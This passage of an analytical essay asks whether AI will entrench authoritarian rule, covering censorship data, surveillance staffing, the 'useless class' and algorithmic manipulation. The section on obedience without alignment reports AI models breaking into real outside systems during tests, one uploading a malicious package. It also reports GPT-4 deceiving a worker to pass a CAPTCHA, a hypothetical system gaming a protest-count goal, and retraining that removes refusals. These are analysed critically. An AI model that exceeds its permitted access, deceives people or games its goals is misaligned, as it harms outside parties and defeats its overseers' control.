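Gehlbach and colleagues study another remedy in a formal model. In a very repressive state, the ruler has to decide whether to send out the police without knowing if the threat is real. Semicompetitive elections, which let some discontent show under the ruler's control, make the choice easier. They can also lead to more repression, since the ruler now has a better idea of when repression is worthwhile. In the model, fear also helps dictators by hiding the ruler's popularity from the opposition too. Even if thirty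 percent of the country opposes the ruler, each opponent may feel almost alone.

### Doctored statistics and feedback loops

Farrell applied the information problem to AI in a 2019 blog post, *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*. He suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that the weaknesses of machine learning and of authoritarian rule would reinforce each other. Machine-learning systems repeat the errors in their training examples, and authoritarian governments are bad at noticing errors because they punish people who point them out. Farrell was arguing against what he described as the emerging wisdom in Washington, that machine learning was turning China into an all-efficient "Technocratic Leviathan". On that view, phones and cameras would record everything and software would make sense of the recordings, ending dictators' old ignorance.

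Three years later he developed it with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace in *Spirals of Delusion*, which replied to Harari directly. Part of their argument is that officials whose promotion depends on a statistic will find a way to improve it. The worst case on record is probably China's Great Leap Forward. In 1958 local officials reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. A machine-learning system trained on the 1958 reports would have wrongly predicted a large harvest in 1959.

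The other part concerns feedback loops like the one O'Neil found in the scoring of convicts, where a prediction helps to produce the data that confirm it. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023) describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave Oakland's 2010 drug arrest records to PredPol, a program that tells police where to expect crime. The program recommended sending officers mainly to a poor Black neighbourhood, although survey data showed drug use all over the city. Lum and Isaac then simulated police following this advice. Officers found drugs where they looked, and adding the new arrests to the records strengthened the program's original prediction.

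Lum and Isaac could expose the loop because they had the arrest records, an independent survey to compare them with, and the freedom to publish. A critic of a police system in Beijing might have none of these. This is why Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect such loops to be more common and more harmful under authoritarian rule. Their reasoning is good, but correction is slow even in an open society, and some American police forces kept using this kind of software for years after the Oakland study came out.

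*Spirals of Delusion* stated its arguments boldly, but Farrell later described them as plausibility claims. Neither Farrell nor Harari had measurements to support his position. Farrell was pleased when a doctoral student in California independently produced some.

### Yang's experiment

The student was Eddie Yang, now a political scientist at Purdue University. In 2023 he called his argument the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprinted the abstract of that version. The later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, uses the term "authoritarian data problem" but reports the same main results. The *American Journal of Political Science* has accepted it, according to Purdue University (2025).

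Yang tested AI as a censor. A censor has to decide which posts are politically sensitive enough to remove, and a machine-learning censor learns this from earlier posts. If people have stopped writing sensitive things, it has fewer examples to learn from. Farrell and Pluralistic describe the experiment, which went roughly as follows:

1. Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They date from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before the platforms had orders to censor certain posts about it, so people were writing more freely than usual.
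2. He obtained the model that a Chinese social media company uses to rate how politically sensitive a post is, and ran all the posts through it. The ratings gave him a standard to measure other systems against.
3. He then imitated repression. The ratings told him which posts cautious users would have held back or toned down, and he could make these imaginary users more or less cautious.
4. He trained AI on what was left and checked how well it could recognise sensitive posts.

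The more repression beforehand, the less accurate the AI became. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy suffered most during political crises. The AI's design makes this likely, because in a crisis people stop being careful and write things it has hardly ever seen. A ruler has little use for an AI censor that works well in quiet months but badly during an uprising.

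Yang then tried to improve the AI's accuracy by adding training data. Even a great many more posts of the same kind helped only negligibly, but posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where they could speak more openly, helped significantly. These posts included the kind of language that people avoided on Weibo. The AI still did much worse than the same AI trained on uncensored Chinese posts, according to Pluralistic.

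The Twitter result suggests, uncomfortably, that free speech in democracies helps dictatorships build better tools of repression. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes this effect and one in the other direction, in which propaganda from dictatorships affects AI in democracies. A reader of Farrell's post recalled an old joke that if communism took over the world, the Soviets would still keep Finland capitalist so that somebody would know the prices of goods.

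Yang's study is the best evidence for the objection, but it covers less than Harari's argument about running a country. Yang measured how well an AI censors social media, which is a different job from predicting an epidemic or planning a railway. Repression probably distorts railway data less, because people have little reason to lie to a government about how often they take the train.

The design also has weaknesses. Yang simulated the self-censorship, so the result depends on how closely his simulation matches the behavior of frightened people. He measured accuracy against another censor's model, which can have blind spots of its own. The early pandemic posts were freer than usual, but their writers still had reason to be careful. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the outbreak. If the "uncensored" posts came from wary people,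 the experiment probably understates how much repression reduces the censor's accuracy.

### Why human censors still have jobs

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Law (2026) writes that real censors also face the problem Yang simulated. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, so he is not a neutral source, and he draws on other people's research instead of running his own tests. He writes that human reviewers used to read and delete posts, but by 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, too many for that method. Platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use AI to scan text, pictures and video as people post them.

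Users respond with puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. This is one reason Law doubts that foreign posts can fill the gap for long. People on Twitter have less need of such codes, so an AI trained on their posts may miss the codes on Weibo. He advises Chinese speakers abroad to write as plainly as they can, so that censors can't learn the codes from them. Foreign contractors also help little, because they don't know the culture well enough to understand the jokes. So AI screens the posts first, and humans decide the doubtful cases. Law cites a leak, analysed by the group InterSecLab, which suggests that the surveillance systems China exports divide the work in the same way. Software flags suspicious users and traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity.

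Law writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read", but his own opening story makes the claim look too strong. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Mentions of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them. One WeChat user reported that a joke about immortality never reached the colleague it was meant for. No AI could have learned this topic from old examples, but an official can add a phrase to a list in minutes. A new idea seems to spread for hours or days before censors block it, which may be long enough for a protest.

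If people have to make up for the machines' weaknesses, the data problem may raise a dictatorship's spending before it weakens the dictatorship's control. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. He says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost much. A rich dictatorship can probably afford expensive censorship, but a poorer one that buys the same software may not be able to pay the staff.

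### Too many suspects

Even if the data were honest, a government looking for a small number of dangerous people would face a difficulty that Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also accuses more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse.

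The numbers get bad quickly because organised opponents are rare. Take a city of 10 million people with 1,000 organisers, or one in every 10,000. The first detector in the table has a low threshold. It recognises 99 percent of organisers and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of everyone else. The second has a higher threshold, with rates of 80 percent and 0.1 percent. (All the rates are invented.)

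| Detector | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Organisers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: 99% and 1% | 990 | 10 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| High threshold: 80% and 0.1% | 800 | 200 | about 10,000 | about 7% |
| Low threshold first, then an independent check with the second detector's rates | 792 | 208 | about 100 | about 89% |

With the low threshold, the police get a list of about 101,000 names, and about 99 out of 100 of those people are innocent. The police can ignore most of the list, which makes the system pointless, or they can harass 100,000 innocent people and give them a grievance. With the high threshold, the list is shorter, but 200 organisers remain free, which is more than enough to start a demonstration.

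Anastasopoulos and Lian correctly conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", but the last row of the table shows that a regime can get uncomfortably close. If the police run a second check on the 101,000 people from the first list, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only about 100 innocent people remain. In practice, the mistakes tend to overlap. For example, a courier who crosses the city at night and talks to dozens of strangers will look odd both in phone records and on camera. Even so, a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once, so the dilemma is less fixed than they suggest.

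Their other arguments are harder to answer. One is that people who know what the system looks for move to private chats, invent new slang or leave their phones at home, much as Harari's paradox of historical knowledge would predict. Another is that officials distort the figures, hiding incidents if Beijing demands stability and exaggerating threats if it demands vigilance. A regime in this position doesn't even know its detector's error rates, so it could hardly give a police chief honest figures for the percentages in the table, which he would want to know first.

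They expect the result to be "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control around sensitive moments, provoke a backlash and then abruptly loosen control. Their main example is the health code, a phone app China used to control movement during the pandemic. A green, yellow or red code decided whether somebody could travel or enter a building, and some people with red codes had to quarantine without an explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions. Police later detained some of the protesters.

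The example fits the theory only loosely. The app rated the risk of infection, not of dissent. Officials in Henan reportedly used the codes against the depositors on purpose, so a badly set threshold wasn't the problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention the economic strain that pushed Beijing to change course. The story is better evidence that arbitrary digital control makes people angry than that a prediction system must swing between extremes.

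They also point out that surveillance works partly by bluff. People who believe the system sees everything will censor themselves even where nobody is watching. A ruler who relies on fear may therefore care less about 100,000 false alarms than the table suggests. But false alarms also show people that obedience won't protect them, which gives them less reason to obey.

### How much a regime needs to know

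A defender of Harari could answer that newer AI will detect the pretence. Today's language models are trained on text from all over the world, including plenty of uncensored Chinese, so to some extent they already have the foreign data that helped in Yang's experiment. They are also good at working out meaning from context, which is how people understand puns.

However, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in six studies, reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, that government control of the media already affects what such models write through their training data. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, describe a similar "censorship bias" in models that learn from sanitised text. But these studies examine the models' answers, which may not tell us much about how well the models recognise veiled dissent.

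Chinese chatbots are also required to avoid certain subjects. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan of Stanford describes asking one of them, DeepSeek, about visiting the Great Wall. It deleted the whole conversation when Mao came up. A security ministry could presumably run a version without the filter. Pan adds that the same models are producing vast amounts of new text for a government to sort through, and she doesn't know whether monitoring will get cheaper overall. The idea that language models will solve the dictator's problem is reasonable, but it has not yet been tested directly.

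A better-supported reply is that governments can watch what people do instead of what they say. A man who praises the leader online still reveals his movements through his phone and his habits through his purchases. Chinese officials have long understood this. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that he distrusted the province's economic figures and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. Sensor readings also reach the capital without a local official summarizing them. In Truex's interview, Molly Roberts, a specialist on Chinese censorship, says that machines could let a government avoid relying on people whose incentives differ from its own.

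*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), accepts that face recognition and movement tracking have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Anastasopoulos and Lian also grant that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. But behaviour reveals less about motives. Phone records can show that 5,000 people came to a square, but not how many others wanted to come and were afraid to. Behavioural data is also only harder to fake, not impossible, as the red codes in Henan suggest.

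The best-supported reply is that a regime may need only enough information to repress people, not enough to govern them well. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) compared changes in Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance with changes over the same period in counties that hadn't. Surveillance increased targeted arrests and reduced public goods, the services that benefit everyone. Xu's explanation is that monitoring helps a ruler pick out radical opponents, which reduces the need to keep the whole population content. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) also found that buying more face-recognition AI suppressed later unrest in China.

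These findings weaken the objection, because the data were good enough to help the police. But they don't support Harari's argument about efficiency, since the counties Xu studied became better at arrests and worse at looking after people. A dictatorship like that could last a long time without outperforming other governments. The Chinese Communist Party, after all, stayed in power through a famine that its own false statistics had helped to cause.

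Some regimes survive even when their surveillance fails. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women went on defying the rules, and that in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by having protesters shot, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000. This required thousands of men willing to fire, but very little information about what Iranians thought.

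## Machines that always obey and people who are no longer needed

The men who fired on the crowds in Iran could have refused. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers sent to put down a revolt over bread joined it instead, and the tsar abdicated within the week. Any ruler who needs people to do his shooting, his spying and the country's ordinary work has to keep enough of them willing. In the *Atlantic* essay, Harari claims that AI will do what it is told and that the economy may stop needing a large part of the population. Together, these claims suggest that rulers may no longer depend on people's willingness. This part of his case is the furthest from the existential-risk books, whose writers worried mostly about machines that don't do what their makers want.

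### A tool that never rebels

Harari worries that AI "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", and that people who already have power will almost certainly use AI to get more of it. He dismisses the science fiction plot in which computers become conscious and soon try to kill everyone, because he sees no particular reason to think that AI will become conscious as it becomes more intelligent.

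Susskind's *Future Politics* helps to show what an obedient machine could do for a government. A police officer can let a speeding driver off, but has nothing to decide if the car can't speed. Susskind expects governments and companies to enforce more and more rules by making the forbidden act impossible instead of punishing it later. Scrutiny supports this kind of force, because a system has to identify someone before it can lock them out. He regrets the loss of small freedoms, such as getting away with dodging a fare.

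A government could use the same method for larger things. It could keep a station gate shut for a known protester, or block his bank card on the morning of a demonstration, without relying on someone on the spot who might quietly ignore the order.

### The useless class

Harari argues that older machines competed with people mainly in manual skills, while AI also competes in cognitive skills, and he knows of no third kind in which humans will always be ahead. He expects new jobs to appear, many of them in teams of people and computers, but most will demand expertise that an unskilled labourer doesn't have. The teams may not last. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a human working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but by 2018 the human partner no longer added value.

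He also thinks employers may replace people who are still better at the job. If a laboratory produces a new medicine, a company could update a billion AI doctors within a second, but nobody can update every human doctor at once. In *21 Lessons* he worries that one bad update could also harm a billion patients. Adults will have to retrain repeatedly, and by 2050 some may have no work because they lack the education or the mental stamina to start over. Harari calls them a "useless class", meaning useless to the economy, not that their lives have no worth.

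Harari writes that people who lose their economic value "might also come to lose their political power". The revolutionaries of Russia, China and Cuba had something to withhold because they were vital to their economies. Harari thinks irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation because people whom nobody needs have nothing to withhold. In *Homo Deus* he had already argued that governments that depended on millions of conscripts had a reason to value ordinary people.

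If machines always obey and people are no longer needed, people can no longer resist a government by refusing to cooperate. A conscript can refuse to fire, an informant can keep quiet about a neighbour, and a miner can strike, but none of this works against a government that has obedient machines to do the same jobs. Harari makes the two claims next to each other in the essay but never sets out the full argument.

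A ruler could also benefit long before he had replaced everybody. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of n people, and each independently refuses with probability p. The chance that all comply is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, five hundred people will all comply less than 1 percent of the time, while five people will all comply 95 percent of the time. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch one another and a commander can pick the loyal ones. One refusal also rarely stops a massacre. But a first refusal can lead others to consider refusing, and a small unit is less likely to have one.

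### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany is the best-documented case of how much labour a surveillance state used to need. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, opened mail, listened in on citizens, broke into flats and worked to disrupt opposition groups. The archive that took over its files, the BStU, gives 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. About one in sixty of the country's roughly 16.7 million inhabitants therefore worked for the Stasi, officially or unofficially.

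The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, describes the informants as the regime's most important instrument of repression. About 173,000 of them worked for the domestic security departments. The foreign intelligence branch ran another 13,400 in East Germany and 1,550 in West Germany. According to a research report by the BStU, the total comes mainly from the Stasi's own statistics for 31 December 1988. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in 2013 that the real number was closer to 110,000.

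Russell repeats a far higher estimate in *Human Compatible*, that more than a quarter of East Germany's working-age adults were informants. The country had about 11 million people of working age.

| Count | People | As a share of working-age adults |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, 1988 | 91,015 | 0.8% |
| Informants active at the end of 1988 | 189,000 | 1.7% |
| Everyone who informed at some time between 1950 and 1989 (historians' estimate) | about 600,000 | 5.5% |
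| The estimate in *Human Compatible* | about 2.8 million | 25% |

The higher estimate may include people who only ever passed on a tip, but even the count for all four decades is far below Russell's figure. His point that this much control took great resources remains true with the smaller figures. But they show that the old surveillance state was easier to staff than his readers would think, since about one working-age adult in forty was enough.

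But 91,000 staff weren't enough to watch everybody. Some were bodyguards and passport inspectors, and following one person round the clock takes perhaps eight officers, allowing for shifts and days off. If the whole staff had done nothing else, they could have followed about 11,000 people, fewer than one inhabitant in a thousand. Harari makes the same point about Romania in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his later work. By his figures, the Securitate, the secret police of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still couldn't track everyone all the time. A future Ceaușescu could use phones, cameras and drones to watch people, and AI to analyse the data.

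This part of the argument is strong, because a phone that its owner carries everywhere can record more than eight officers could. But machines are less good at the work of an informant in a church group or a circle of friends, who won people's trust and sometimes tried to influence them.

East Germany's government fell even though the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition. It couldn't count on people to shoot. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of police and soldiers, who had prepared for a fight but stood back. The Soviet Union wasn't going to help, the leadership in Berlin gave the forces there no clear order, and some members of the workers' militia hadn't turned up. By 4 December civil rights activists were occupying the Stasi's offices in Erfurt, as the BStU recounts, and in January a crowd stormed its headquarters in Berlin.

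Informants are therefore easier to replace with machines than soldiers are, and no government has yet replaced its soldiers. Both sides in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones, but human crews flew or supervised most of them, and both sides were still short of infantry in 2025.

### Obedience without alignment

Harari expects AI to obey rather than rebel because it probably won't become conscious, but a machine can act against its owner's wishes without feeling anything. Obedience is also different from alignment with what the owner intends. If a dictator tells a system to bring the number of recorded protests down to zero, and it switches off the cameras that record them, it has obeyed his instruction but hasn't done what he meant.

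Harari later gave Facebook as a real case of this kind. He told Spotmedia that the company gave its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site longer, and by trial and error they found that hatred and outrage did this well. According to Facebook's internal research, the algorithms chose and automatically played 53 percent of the videos people watched in Myanmar. Some were hate-filled conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority, and Harari thinks they contributed to the massacres of 2016 and 2017.

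In 2026 several AI systems went too far in carrying out their orders. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and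 The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The Claude models continued their assigned hacking task in the wrong place, but they weren't rebelling. This would only partly reassure a ruler, because an AI police force with the same fault probably wouldn't spare a demonstrator out of pity but might raid a government ministry by mistake. Harari's "always" is too strong, although failures of this sort are unlike the refusals that have saved crowds in the past.

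Commercial chatbots refuse some orders, such as requests to help make a weapon, because the companies that built them trained them to. Someone who can retrain a model can often remove these refusals. Whether an AI would refuse an order to fire on a crowd therefore depends a good deal on who trained it. A dictator has to deal with a foreign company's rules if he rents its model, but he can leave such rules out if he trains his own.

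### What workers can still withhold

The labour market so far shows little sign that people have become economically irrelevant. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

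Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. They can overstate it because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and understate it because they leave out people who were never hired.

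The unemployment rate is only a rough measure of workers' leverage. A strike works if stopping work costs the employer enough. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in their work. American dockworkers shut the ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. They won a raise of about 62 percent over six years and, the following January, protections against automation. Both groups had leverage because machines couldn't yet do their jobs, and they used some of it to limit automation. Harari's date for the useless class was 2050, so low unemployment in 2026 can't show that he was wrong.

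Oil-rich autocracies offer an older test of whether people have less say in government when it needs them less. A government funded by oil needs little from most of its citizens. It can tax them lightly, buy their consent with jobs and benefits, and pay for a large police force. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

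Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, some back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

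Even if Ross is right, the Gulf states don't fit Harari's argument well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and can't vote. The economy can't run without foreign workers, but an employer can send any one of them home and hire another. The economy depends much less on citizens, yet the region's rulers try to keep them content. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending, including on housing and wages. Pensioners in democracies are another exception, because few of them work but politicians still court them for their votes.

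Being needed economically seems to give people power only if they are also hard to replace and able to organise, and votes can give people power even when they are not needed. So Harari's inference that useless people will be powerless is most convincing where elections are already a façade. It would be more convincing still in an autocracy with automated police. The Saudi king, for all his oil money, still has to hire guards, and a ruler who did not need them would have less reason to be as generous as he is.

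An oil state also has to hire people to pump the oil. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and by the end of December exports had stopped. He left the country in January. Tens of thousands of workers had great leverage because the state depended on the oil they produced. The engineers who kept an automated state's data centres and power stations running would have similar leverage, unless machines could do that work too.

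### Harari changes his mind

In 2018 Harari called AI "a tool and a weapon", but by 2024 he was saying that it isn't a tool. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine before that year's American election, he says that the owner of a printing press decides what to print and the owner of an atom bomb decides which city to bomb, whereas an AI can make such decisions itself. He now calls AI an agent, and he repeated the point at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

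*Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, turns this into a warning to dictators. Harari argues that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their own subordinates than from democratic revolutions. One of his examples, excerpted on a reader's page titled *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, is the Roman emperor Tiberius. While living on Capri, Tiberius let a subordinate named Sejanus control both his bodyguards and his communications with the outside world, and Sejanus became the true centre of power. Tiberius got rid of him by conspiring with another officer, Macro, who in Harari's telling had Tiberius killed a few years later.

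An AI that filtered everything a dictator read would be in Sejanus's position. The dictator could trust it and risk becoming its puppet, or set up a human institution to supervise it, which might also limit his own power. Robinson adds in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a 2026 review for Philosophy Now, that "You can't send an AI to the gulag." Harari thinks democracies are better protected. He told Spotmedia that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would have to manipulate only one paranoid individual.

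Sejanus wanted power for himself, and it's less clear why an AI would. To explain this, Harari relies on the alignment problem. Robinson recounts that Harari cites a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had to get past a puzzle designed to keep out robots. It asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve the puzzle and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker became suspicious. The researchers gave it more help than the story suggests. The test shows that a system can deceive someone to finish a task, which is far short of controlling a government. But Harari now accepts that a machine can pursue a goal without having any desires, a distinction he missed in 2018. He told Spotmedia that he still sees no sign of computers becoming conscious, but he no longer concludes from this that they will always obey.

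For now, the new Sejanus is more likely to be a person, such as the engineer who holds the passwords, or a foreign supplier. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026), a New York Times interview, Harari compared AIs to immigrants whose political loyalty is in doubt. He expects them to be loyal at first to the United States and China, and later probably only to themselves. The first expectation requires no speculation about what machines might want, since a small dictatorship that buys its policing software from Beijing gives Beijing a hold over its police.

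A careful dictator could try to protect himself by using several AIs from different makers, just as many dictators have kept rival security services so that none grew too strong. Harari leaves this out when he imagines one machine and one paranoid man. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied the related dangers of AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence.

Harari has only partly adopted the existential-risk view. In *Nexus* he writes that people who look for totalitarian nightmares mainly in China, Russia or a post-democratic America misunderstand the danger, because nonhuman intelligence threatens them all. But he told Spotmedia that a single computer deciding to kill all humans is extremely unlikely, and that he fears surveillance empires managed by millions of AIs. He named Myanmar as one turning point in his thinking. The violence there happened before he wrote in an essay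 that AI would probably always obey, so if it changed his mind, it did so slowly.

The 2018 claim survives in a weaker form, because a ruler only needs machines that obey more reliably than conscripts, not ones that always obey. He may tolerate a machine that kills the wrong people more readily than a soldier who won't fire. But he also faces the risk described in *Nexus*, that the more he hands over to AI, the harder it becomes for him to notice that it has stopped doing what he wants. If engineers learn to make AI do exactly what its owner intends, they will reduce that risk for dictators too.

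## Whether algorithms can "hack" human choices

A ruler would need far fewer soldiers, obedient or otherwise, if he could make people want what he wanted. Harari thinks technology may soon allow this, and calls it hacking humans. He means knowing people well enough, from biological and behavioural data, to predict and manipulate their choices. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, puts the danger as a formula:

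B × C × D = AHH

B is biological knowledge, C is computing power and D is data. AHH is the ability to hack humans, and doubles as a scream.

The formula multiplies its factors, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. This fits Harari's explanation of why the Gestapo and the KGB couldn't hack people, which is that nobody understood biology well enough or had the computing power to study millions of people. Beyond this, the formula can't be used for calculation, because its factors have no units and Harari doesn't say how large the product has to be. It also leaves out access, since even someone who knows everything about a voter can't change his vote without a way to reach him.

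### Predicting, reading and changing

In the speech, Harari says that a system that understands us better than we understand ourselves can predict and manipulate our feelings and decisions. These abilities don't always come together. An insurer can predict roughly how many 19-year-old drivers will crash, but can't make any of them brake. A nurse can see that a patient is frightened without knowing what he will do. A supermarket can sell more chocolate by putting it next to the till, without knowing anything about the customers.

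When these books came out, the evidence was strongest for prediction. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers to distinguish Democrats from Republicans correctly in 85 percent of cases. Two years later Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that a computer with about 300 of a person's Likes could judge their personality better than their spouse could. Harari describes the second study in *Homo Deus*. The study's main comparison measured accuracy against people's own questionnaire answers, so it couldn't show that the computer knew them better than they knew themselves.

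Predicting how someone's life will go is much harder. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of some 4,000 American families. The teams tried to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades and whether the family would lose its home. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information.

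One of Harari's Davos examples hardly depends on predicting people's choices. He asks what would happen to a country if somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knew the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist, including their affairs and corrupt dealings. The threat here is blackmail, which the KGB practised without much computing power. This is probably his most believable scenario, but blackmail only works on people with secrets and something to lose, so nobody could use it to control a whole electorate.

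### The bracelet

In the *Atlantic* essay, Harari imagines North Koreans having to wear a bracelet that records what they do and say, along with their blood pressure and brain activity. If someone looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un and the sensors detect signs of anger, that person is in the gulag the next day. In the version he gave at Davos, a man claps and smiles during a speech on the radio, but the bracelet reveals how he feels. The objection about preference falsification would not apply if such a device worked, because the regime would no longer depend on what people said.

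For this to work, the bracelet has to measure the body accurately in daily life, anger has to produce a physical signal that other states don't, and the regime has to know what the wearer is angry about. Watches already record pulse all day, but brain activity is much harder to measure. The amygdala, the region Harari names, lies deep in the brain, where no wrist sensor can observe it, and it responds to fear and surprise as well as anger.

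In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal emotions. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30 percent of the time. People also scowl when concentrating or confused, and expressions vary between cultures and situations. Software can learn to detect a scowl, but anyone who infers anger from it will often be wrong.

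Pulse and blood pressure have the same weakness. Governments have long experience of it from polygraphs, or lie detectors, which rely on such signals. In 2003 America's National Research Council calculated that if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph set to catch 8 of the spies, nearly 1,600 innocent employees would also fail.

People would wear a bracelet every day, which gives it one advantage over a polygraph. If a man's pulse jumps at fifty speeches and never at a football match, the regime learns that he reacts to speeches, though perhaps only out of fear. Machine learning could also fit a separate model to each wearer instead of looking for a universal sign of anger. But it would need examples labelled by whether this man was angry with Kim at the time. Only he knows the correct labels, and he has every reason to lie. The regime could collect honest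 examples from volunteers abroad, much as Yang improved his censor with posts from Twitter, but volunteers in Seoul don't listen to Kim with the same fear.

Brain scanners have come closer to reading thoughts. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas built a decoder that could produce the gist of a story someone was hearing or imagining. Each volunteer first had to spend about 16 hours in a scanner the size of a small car. The decoder failed on people it hadn't been trained on, and volunteers could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. So even the best method needed the person's cooperation, which the North Korean in Harari's example wouldn't give.

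### Facebook's experiments on its users

The most important evidence of the period about changing what people do came from Facebook. Zuboff uses two of Facebook's experiments to argue that a company can shape people's behaviour without their noticing.

The first experiment took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million adults saw a reminder to vote at the top of their Facebook feed. It had a link to polling places, a button reading "I Voted" and up to six pictures of friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 people saw the reminder without the pictures of friends, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records.

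People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The reminder without faces had no effect. Voting also spread to close friends of the people who saw the message, and Bond and colleagues estimate 340,000 extra votes in total, 280,000 of them from this indirect effect. The researchers repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a direct effect of 0.24 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.44, and a total of about 270,000 extra votes.

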